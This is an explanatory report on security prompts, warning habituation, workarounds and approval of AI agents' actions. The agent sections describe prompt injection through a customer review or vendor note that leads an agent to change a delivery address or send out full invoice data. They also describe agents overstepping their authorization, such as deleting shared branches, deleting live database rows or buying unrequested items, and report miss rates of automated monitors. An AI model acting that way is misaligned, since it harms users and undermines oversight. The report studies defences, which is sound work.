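The BYU Marriott announcement *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) says that changing the appearance of warnings led people to heed them "20 percent more of the time." That is a useful gain, but the changes only slow habituation, and three weeks is short compared with the years someone may shop at the same site. People who expect a real warning to look different every time may also find it harder to spot a fake one.

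Showing fewer security prompts may not be enough if people see many other messages. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. This can happen even when people consciously know the difference. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from notifications or required a different kind of response. A shop that uses the same dialog box to offer a discount and to confirm a $900 order therefore teaches customers to dismiss both.

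The browser data fit this account. In 2013, Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error 82% of the time and the expired-certificate error 57% of the time, and they clicked through the common one faster. The redesigned Chrome warning may have kept its effect for months partly because most users saw at most one certificate warning a month.

### Prompts that force people to look

If people no longer look at a prompt, a designer can make them stop before they continue. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several ways to do this. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the page for the third game, where a fake Windows message asked for permission to install a plug-in. The message listed the publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. In all, 2,277 people reached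 the message.

In another experiment, people answered the same message as many times as they could in five minutes. One line of the message only counted how many they had dismissed, until it changed to an instruction to choose the other answer. The table combines the two experiments.

| Design | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Noticed the changed line at once, after many repetitions |
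|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Important text in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a short delay | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Retyping the important text | 60% | 32% | 73% |

With the plain message, people installed software from the fake publisher almost as often as from the real one. The other three designs reduced installations from the fake publisher by a third or more and barely affected installations from the real one. A shop needs a confirmation prompt with the same selective effect, which the Chrome experiment couldn't measure.

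Bright text worked well the first time but was no better than the plain message after many repetitions, so a designer who tests prompts only on people who have never seen them could easily choose the wrong one. Some people noticed the odd spelling of the name and installed the software anyway, often because they thought their antivirus program would protect them.

The 2013 repetition experiment had no group that saw the message only a few times, so it couldn't measure how much attention people had lost. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment with such a group in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). With more repetition of the plain message, the share of people who responded when its text changed fell to about a third. Some designs with a forced delay also became less effective, but the two that made people interact with the changed text did not. Repeating a message many times in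 one session is a severe test of attention, but it can't show whether people would still read what they type after doing it every week for a year.

These designs also slow people down, even when nothing is wrong. Retyping took the longest, followed by moving the mouse across the text. Another experiment in the 2013 paper showed that the designs can also put people off harmless actions. In it, a game asked for extra access to the computer. The harmless version asked to store a website cookie, and the dangerous one asked for access to all files.

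| Design | Agreed to the harmless request | Agreed to the dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message | 57% | 51% |
| Highlight and 5-second delay | 36% | 27% |
| Highlight and 10-second delay | 24% | 19% |
| Retyping the request | 23% | 7% |

The longer delay made people refuse both requests more often without helping them tell the two apart. Retyping stopped most people from agreeing to the dangerous request, but it also more than halved the share who agreed to the harmless one. The groups with a delay or retyping had about 30 to 40 people for each request, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a shop that made everyone retype the price would probably lose some customers who had read it correctly the first time.

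### Older and less experienced people

There is little evidence about older people. In the Android survey, Felt and colleagues found that older respondents tended to answer fewer questions correctly, with a correlation of −0.26 between age and score. Age therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores, so many older respondents did better than many younger ones. Only 5% of the respondents, about 15 people, were over 62. How long someone had owned an Android phone made no detectable difference.

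Technical experience doesn't reliably make people more careful. In Firefox, Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 18% of malware warnings, compared with 7% for Windows users. In Chrome, however, Linux users clicked through a smaller share than Windows users. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' interviews for *Bridging the Gap*, experienced users said they would heed a certificate warning on a bank's website, while novices said they wouldn't. But the researchers also observed that experts dismiss warnings they understand but consider unimportant.

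Explaining a risk better might therefore help a novice who doesn't understand it, but might not change the behavior of an expert who feels safe. Both would benefit from a prompt that appears only when they have a decision to make.

### Which changes help?

Showing fewer prompts has the most consistent support. Akhawe and Felt advise designers to estimate how often a new warning will appear before adding it. Felt's Android team recommended hiding permissions with no clear risk, such as connecting to a Bluetooth device, because warnings about harmless things teach people that all warnings are unimportant. For the T-shirt shop, that means asking a customer to confirm when she is about to pay, but not when she adds something to her basket or changes a color.

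The prompt should also state the specific consequence. The Android researchers suggested replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan," which the phone's owner might care about. The evidence that better wording alone helps is weaker, since Chrome's new text had almost no effect on what people did. The placement of the information seems to matter more. Chrome put the type of certificate error in its main message, and click-through rates differed by 24 percentage points between errors. Firefox put the same details in a second message that appeared only after people had started to bypass the warning, and the type of error made little difference. A shop should therefore show the total, the items and the delivery address in the prompt itself, and point out anything unusual, such as a new address, so that the customer has something to check beyond "Are you sure?"

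A safe default is the change with the largest measured effect on behavior. For an order, this means that the goods stay in the basket until the customer confirms, and closing the message doesn't buy anything. But a shop shouldn't hide the button to continue, as Chrome does, because most customers have a good reason to press it. Stronger obstacles make more sense for rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a large sum to a new payee.

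### Why typing and waiting don't stop an agent

An agent working in the shopper's browser may encounter the same confirmation prompt. A five-second delay hardly hinders the agent. Retyping a name is also easy for a program that reads every line, and the survey agent passed 99.8% of attention checks. These designs help people who have stopped looking at familiar messages, but an agent's mistakes usually have other causes. An agent following hostile instructions from a customer review can copy the wrong payee's name perfectly. The typed name therefore doesn't show that the shopper read the prompt. Whether she would catch the mistake in an approval prompt is a separate question.

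These steps are often slowest for people who already struggle with CAPTCHAs. Retyping is harder for someone with dyslexia or a tremor, and a design that requires dragging a mouse across the text excludes people who use only a keyboard. In the 2013 experiments, the researchers also turned off pasting so that nobody could copy the text without reading it. A website that blocked pasting at login and offered no other way to log in would fail the newer accessibility rule.

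## Does approving each action catch the dangerous ones?

Only the shopper can answer an approval prompt, but she can answer it without reading it. Most of the direct evidence on how well people review an agent's actions comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer and may ask for permission dozens of times in a session.

### What the person sees

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug, and the agent tries to test its work. The resulting prompt, shown in Anthropic's documentation, gives a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command, then asks whether to proceed. The developer can refuse, approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about similar commands, or approve it and let an automated reviewer take over from there.

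"Don't ask again" creates a standing permission, a rule that approves later actions in advance. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes the same choice for its browser agent, where a user can allow a single action or always allow actions on a site. If the shopper always allowed actions on the T-shirt shop's site, the agent could change the delivery address without asking her. Rules can also forbid actions, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that these rules apply even when the user has turned prompts off.

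Products differ in how often they ask for approval. Claude Code at first asked before every file change and every shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*). OpenAI's Operator asked before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some risky tasks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

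In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents and found that they tended toward one of two extremes, either prompting users constantly or relying on an automated reviewer that users could barely see into or control. Anthropic has since moved toward automated review. New Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have started with it since August 2026, and its browser agent's side panel now starts with it too (Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*).

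### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with an experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

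The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer, an AI classifier that judges each action before it runs, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

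Human approval would have added very little to the classifier. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the testers' decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

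The 13.6% figure may be unreliable for several reasons. Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions. The testers were working in somebody else's test environment, so approving a bad command didn't put their own work at risk, while stopping to think slowed them down. Knowing that they were being evaluated, however, may have made them more careful.

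Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this study. These problems mean that an engineer responsible for a live system might do much better than 13.6%, but they don't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

### What users do with their prompts

Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless. If, hypothetically, two prompts in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of all prompts and someone who read none of them would approve 100%. The planted command is better evidence of how carefully people review, because the right answer is known.

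Users' settings are better evidence of how they feel about the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. About 62% had at least once switched prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people have left on.

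*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and found that 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee said that close review defeats the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something." Other interviewees relaxed only when the agent was working in a closed environment where it could do little damage, which is reasonable.

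The other survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), found that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully checked the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because an agent may delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code.

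Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more problems and click through more prompts.

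### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm (such as deleting rows from a live database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under automated review.

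Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Some of them probably also had broad standing rules, which could have let a harmful action run without a prompt.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of which contained serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all six harmful sessions in each mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. The real flagging rates may have been similar, but without those rates, the comparison can't show which mode causes less harm per session.

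### The automated reviewer's own mistakes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes how the classifier works and how often it was wrong at the time. The agent can read files and edit those in the project without review. The classifier judges most other actions, such as running shell commands or fetching web pages. It sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

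| Actions judged | Number | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless ones |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but it comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

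The classifier involves the same trade-off as a bot check. Its fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of unwanted ones. A slower second stage, which rechecks the actions the first stage flagged, cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic could accept more misses partly because frequent interruptions would drive people to switch the protection off.

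Wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean the old versions of the code on her own computer, while the agent tries to delete the ones she shares with colleagues. The classifier has to infer from her words whether she wants this, but she already knows, so an approval prompt could catch a mistake the classifier can't, provided she reads it.

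Outside testers, some of whom worked for Anthropic, have also examined automated review. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran artificial attacks against the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded against any of three Claude models under automated review. This is little evidence of the reviewer's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models without a reviewer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, notes that in a separate stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authorization.

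Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its March post says that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully. The tester study suggests that fewer people do this than one might hope.

### People who don't write software

Yan's own experiment is closer to the T-shirt errand. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond its assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model passed on to them. The third first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

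| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model first, then the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 39.6% |

These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they had an easier job. More than a third of the actions were outside the task, the prompts described each action in plain language, and the session ended after 18 actions. They also had nothing to do but supervise, whereas a developer reviews commands in the middle of other work. Approving an extra wasn't always a mistake, since some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance.

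The AI model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who then approved 46% of what it showed them. An automated reviewer that refers every doubtful action to its user is therefore limited by the user's judgment. A reviewer can avoid this limit by blocking the action and making the agent find another way.

The standing rules did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent did ask, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 35 people in the group, 17 approved at least one action they had earlier said the agent should never take. Yan can't say why this group was more willing to approve. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but they rated their control no higher than the other groups did, and all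 the groups' ratings were high.

### What a more informative prompt costs

Sometimes even a careful person can't tell from the approval prompt that an action is dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hostile instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in this last step reveals that the file contains the full data.

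They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four versions of the prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
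| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, for instance, people read that "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," but not whether this broke the user's instructions.

The more informative prompts made people more selective as well as more cautious. The gap between the approval rates for harmless and unsafe requests grew from 37 percentage points to 62. Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the plausible range for that difference includes zero.

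People also took twice as long to answer the better prompt as the short one, and they found the work much more demanding. Answering fifty such prompts would take nearly half an hour. The prompt also can't show a consequence that the software behind it has missed. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

A developer might accept a 33-second prompt a few times a day but would presumably start skimming if every command came with one. It is therefore tempting to ask less often, and about more important decisions.

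### Are a few large decisions easier to review?

The best-known evidence for asking for approval less often comes from Claude Code. Users reject only 3% of its permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they evidently read and evaluate the plans.

However, a developer may reject a safe plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a dangerous action was caught. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues intervened mostly for reasons like these. About 65% stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Reviewing a plan lets the owner decide whether she wants the work done this way, which she can judge better than anyone else. Approving a shell command more often requires judging whether it is safe, and many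 users don't have the knowledge to tell.

In Yan's study, asking people for approval less often didn't by itself improve their decisions. The group with ten prompts saw the same seven unrequested actions as the group with 18, and blocked slightly fewer of them. This is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts automatically make each decision better, but 18 prompts may be too few to tire anybody, so asking less often could still help over a long working day.

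*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested plans more directly by having 48 people supervise an agent on live websites in four different ways. Agents attempted fewer problematic actions when supervision centered on a plan. But once supervisors could see a problematic action, those with a plan were not comparably better at stopping it. Agreeing on a plan seems to help mostly by preventing problematic actions, and much less by making supervisors more alert.

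People can miss faults if they wait until the work is finished to review it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. They readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but often missed the ones that didn't and remained confident in the result. Asking users to confirm partway through may be a better compromise. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), whose tasks included managing a shopping cart, preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming once at the end.

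For the T-shirt errand, the plan might be to buy a medium blue shirt for no more than $30 and send it to the shopper's home. She could easily spot a wrong size or price in the plan. But she would approve it before the agent opened the shop's page, so she couldn't learn from it that a customer review contained a hostile instruction. If that instruction led the agent to change the delivery address, then to catch the change she would need to get another prompt showing the new address before payment, and read it.

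## How do people get around security steps?

Reading a security prompt properly is only one of the things the T-shirt shopper can do with it. Suppose the shop sends a login request to her phone whenever she signs in. She can respond in four ways:

| Response | What she does | What the shop's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Complying | Checks that the request matches the login she just started, then approves it | An approved login |
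| Complying without attention | Approves it without looking | An approved login |
| Giving up | Leaves and buys a T-shirt elsewhere | An unfinished login |
| Working around it | Orders through her sister's account, which is already logged in | An order from her sister |

Three of the four look normal in the shop's records. The fourth, the unfinished login, could also have been a thief stopped by the request. Most of what researchers know about these responses therefore comes from interviews and experiments. These findings suggest that people weigh the burden of a step against the benefit they expect from it, and that carelessness explains less of their behavior than security staff tend to think.

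### Giving up

In the 2023 CAPTCHA study, participants in the sign-up version quit less often when they were paid more for the same puzzles. This is the clearest evidence that whether people give up depends on whether the reward seems worth the effort.

*DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) studied a login step that people had a strong reason to finish. Students at the University of California, Irvine, needed to use a group of university computers for their courses, and after entering a password they had to approve a request on their phones. Nine months of logs covered 2,559 people, nearly all of them students. Approval took 7.8 seconds on average, leaving out the slowest 5%, and 4.35% of logins failed because nobody completed the step.

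That figure counts failed logins, not people who gave up. A student could try again a minute later, though a shop's customer has less reason to. Some of the failures were probably technical, since users complained of problems with the notifications. In a survey of 57 of the users, most found the step easy and annoying.

A shop could directly measure how many orders an optional payment check loses by showing the check to a random half of its customers and comparing completed orders between the two halves. It would also need to compare fraud, because some of the lost orders would have come from people with stolen cards.

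### Why employees wrote passwords down

Employees can't switch to another company's service as customers can, so they are more likely to work around a step that gets in their way. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, collected 139 questionnaires about passwords, about half from one technology company. They also interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm.

Half of the respondents to Adams and Sasse's survey said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. Several people blamed the rules, including one employee who wrote passwords down after being "forced into changing it every month." Half of the respondents used a series of related passwords, such as the same name with a different number each time. Adams and Sasse argue that people confuse these passwords and then write them down. Requiring regular password changes, which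 is meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, can therefore make passwords easier to steal.

The rules also clashed with how people worked. The technology company required individual passwords for work that teams did together, but its employees wanted shared ones. At the construction firm, a department used group passwords even for personal information such as email, and employees rejected them. Yet the firm's employees, who could see that security threats were real, took excellent care of their own passwords.

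An easier password rule wouldn't have helped in every case. One person used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would get the blame if anything went wrong.

### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the burdens and benefits they saw for themselves and for the company. The compliance budget is the total burden an employee will accept for the sake of the company's security, and compliance falls once security steps have used it up.

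If this is right, a company can't judge a new security step in isolation from the existing ones. Suppose an employee will spend ten minutes a day on security and the existing steps take nine. A new two-minute step would put her over her limit, so she would drop something, and she may choose the step that annoys her most, even if it is the most important one.

The budget is a way of thinking about the problem, and 17 interviews can't show how large it is or how sharply compliance falls. According to Beautement and colleagues, a company can also influence where employees think their limit is. The construction firm may be an example, since its employees could see what their effort was for.

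### Unofficial security at work

A larger study shows what employees do once they stop following the official rule. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in the United States and Britain. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many of the same people described breaking the rules:

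| What employees reported | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Security blocked a task they had to do | 53 |
| Following the rules slowed down their work | 47 |
| They used an unapproved method when security blocked a task | 43 |
| They found their own solution because IT support was slow | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used | 37 |
| They used a colleague's account while waiting for access | 13 |
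| They kept copies of files on their own laptops because the connection was unreliable | 12 |

One new team member waited about four months for access to the systems and was about to leave when he got it. Until then, he had used other people's logins, and he could not have done his job if he had followed the rule.

"Shadow security" is the researchers' name for the precautions employees improvise when they can't follow the rules. For example, one employee without an encrypted memory stick used an ordinary one and deleted the files afterwards. This is safer than leaving the files on the stick, but it doesn't protect them if the stick is lost on the way.

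The counts in the table may be too low, because the interviewers asked about company policies and did not press people to admit breaking them. The percentages may also not apply elsewhere, because the participants all worked for one employer and had volunteered through a company newsletter. In *Beyond the Office Walls*, Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub (2024) found similar behavior in interviews with 20 remote workers. Whether these workers followed, ignored or replaced an employer's rule depended on how well it agreed with their own ideas about security.

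Managers and security staff can easily miss these workarounds. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a company may take a lack of complaints as proof that its security works, and eight of the employees said problems they had reported went unnoticed. With AI agents, the workaround is sometimes part of the product, as when a coding agent lets its user approve whole classes of commands in advance. In that case, the company can at least count how many people use it.

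### What a minute a day costs

The workplace studies explain why individuals skip a step. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, asked whether people in general would be better off following security advice. One example was the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing, in which an imitation website steals passwords. Suppose this takes each of 180 million American internet users one minute a day, and an hour of their time is worth $14.50, twice the minimum wage at the time:

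180 million users × 365 minutes ÷ 60 × $14.50 ≈ $15.9 billion a year

Herley put American phishing losses at about $60 million a year. If 0.37% of users become victims each year and each spends ten hours sorting it out, their lost time is worth another $96 million. That brings the total harm to $156 million, so the advice costs about 100 times as much as it could save. To break even, the daily check would have to take less than 0.6 seconds and stop every attack.

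The result doesn't depend much on the hourly rate. At a tenth of that rate, the minute a day would still cost about $1.6 billion. Individual users also had less to gain than the totals suggest, because American banks generally refunded stolen money. Herley concluded that ignoring such advice is rational.

This is a strong argument against asking everybody to spend a minute a day preventing a rare and fairly small loss, but a weaker one against precautions people already take. Thieves stole the $60 million while many users were taking some care, so more care could save at most that much. If everyone stopped being careful, the losses could be much larger.

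### When somebody else pays for the shortcut

The calculation also counts what thieves take from victims and their banks, but one person's shortcut can do much more damage at work, where a single account may give access to a whole company's data.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who each approve two logins a day, 230 days a year, at eight seconds each. That adds up to about 1,020 hours a year, or $51,000 if an hour is worth $50. The step is worth having if it prevents one $1 million break-in about every 20 years. But each employee spends an hour a year on it and would bear almost none of that loss. An employee who stops paying attention may therefore be acting sensibly in her own interest while putting everyone else at risk, including customers whose data the company holds.

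Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires something more than a password to log in, such as approving a request sent to the account owner's phone. If an attacker tries to log in with a stolen password, the owner can stop the login by refusing the request. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* (2024) reports that users accepting such requests from attackers were the underlying cause of 25% of the security incidents the Talos team handled in the first quarter of 2024. The figure covers only incidents serious enough for a company to call in outside help, so it doesn't show how often people accept these requests.

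### Login requests that people did not start

Some attackers send repeated login requests, hoping the account owner will eventually approve one. Microsoft counted about 6,000 such attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023, according to IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024).

People usually don't approve login requests sent by attackers. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1% of users in Microsoft's studies accepted a simple request on the first try. In Cisco's collection of 15,000 attacks from 2023 and 2024, users accepted 5%. If each request had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of five requests would succeed about 5% of the time. But the two companies measured different groups of users, so the match may be a coincidence.

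"Fatigue" may be a misleading name for the problem, because many of the people who accepted requests probably weren't worn down. Cisco Talos found that most of them had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. *Implementing Number Matching*, guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, notes that a confused user may assume that one of the requests is legitimate.

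Even a 1% acceptance rate is unsafe for a company, because an attacker can try many employees. If an attacker has the passwords of 100 employees and sends each of them one request, the chance that at least one accepts is 63%. At a 5% acceptance rate, it is more than 99%. Training that cut the rate from 1% to 0.5% would still leave a 39% chance.

With number matching, the login screen displays a number, and the user must type it into her phone to approve the login. If somebody else started the login, the number is on that person's screen and she doesn't know it, so she can't approve it by tapping without paying attention.

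A similar design, which only asks people to compare two codes, works much less well. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) had 65 people go through 24 logins each. The login screen and the phone each showed a code, and people were supposed to approve only if the codes matched. Some requests came from a simulated attacker and had the wrong code.

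| What the user must do | Can she approve without looking? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Tap "Approve" | Yes | About 1% accepted a first request (Microsoft), and 5% of attacks succeeded (Cisco) |
| Compare two codes, then tap "Approve" | Yes | People accepted about 49.5% of fraudulent logins in the experiment |
| Type the number from the login screen | No | Attacks of this kind stopped in Microsoft's customer tests |

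Participants in the experiment expected a request because they were logging in themselves, while many of the people in the company figures weren't logging in, so the table doesn't show that comparing codes is ten times worse than simply tapping. Longer codes made no significant difference, which makes sense if people weren't comparing them. With number matching, somebody who mistook the attacker's request for her own would type the number from her own screen, and the attacker's login would fail.

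The reasoning for number matching is stronger than the evidence. Weinert worked for Microsoft, which sells the product, and gives no sample size for the customer tests. Those tests also added the login's location and the app's name to the request, so they don't isolate the effect of the number. An attacker may still be able to talk somebody into typing a number, and CISA recommends number matching only to organizations that can't yet use a phishing-resistant method.

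It is also harder for some users than for others. People have to copy a number from one screen to another, so a site that offered no other way to log in would appear to fail the newer accessibility rule.

### Age checks in Australia

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required the largest social media platforms to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Unlike an employer's password rule, this rule affected most of the country's older children at once, and many did not want to comply.

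The online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the ban and again in March and April 2026. According to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026), the share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and 81.5% of the 803 children in the second survey had used such a platform in the previous four weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the declines on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok were statistically significant.

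The 81.5% is not a circumvention rate. At least 39% of the children had used a platform without having their own account. Some of them were probably watching videos without logging in, which the ban allows, and others may have used a relative's account. Since July 2025, by contrast, websites in Britain have had to check all visitors' ages before showing them pornography, so viewing without logging in doesn't avoid the check.

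Even the 42.1% includes many children who may not have had to get around a check. In a commercial survey described in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), only 31% of children had ever gone through a face scan to check their age. Close to half of those, or about 15% of all the children, said they had passed as over 16. Some may have tricked the software, but it may have overestimated the ages of the others. The regulator blamed the platforms for failing to carry out effective checks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study: Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026).

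Some 15-year-olds look older than some 17-year-olds, so stricter scans would turn away some people who are old enough, just as CAPTCHAs block some humans. A survey of 10-to-15-year-olds can't show how many older teenagers and adults the scans already turn away.

Australia's social media ban for under-16s probably reduced the number of accounts, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because there was no comparison group of similar children without a ban, and some children may have become less willing to admit to having an account. *Age-verification flaws undermine Australia’s social media ban for under-16s* (Carey, 2026) reports an earlier analysis that found little evidence that the restrictions were working.

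The eSafety survey also found that most of the children used social media as often in March as before the ban, while their parents knew less about it. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have stopped asking because they assumed the ban had worked.

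## Which controls do not depend on telling people from agents?

An age check, a CAPTCHA and a risk score all fail when they put a visitor in the wrong group. A rule that no new account may send more than ten messages a day avoids this problem because it applies the same limit to an adult, an AI agent and a 14-year-old using her aunt's laptop. But such rules can still burden people, so for each one a site should ask how much it would burden somebody who runs thousands of capable agents, and how much it would burden the person least able to bear it.

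### When abuse pays

An attempt at abuse is worth making when

chance of success × gain from success > cost of the attempt

In a made-up example, a spammer earns 2 cents from each fake account, a scalper earns $100 from each concert ticket resold, and each succeeds in half of their attempts. Both can pay a service to solve CAPTCHAs for them. The seven services that Ousat and colleagues tested in 2026 charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs.

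| | Fake account | Concert ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from success | $0.02 | $100 |
| Most an attempt can cost before it stops paying | $0.01 | $50 |
| CAPTCHAs that buys at $5 per thousand | 2 | 10,000 |
| CAPTCHAs that buys at $0.10 per thousand | 100 | 500,000 |

At the highest price, a third CAPTCHA could make spamming unprofitable, but as many CAPTCHAs as a fan would tolerate still wouldn't deter a scalper. The ticket seller would do better to remove most of the profit from reselling by letting only the buyer use a ticket and taking back unwanted tickets at face value. These rules also inconvenience honest buyers, such as a fan who falls ill and wants to give her ticket to a friend.

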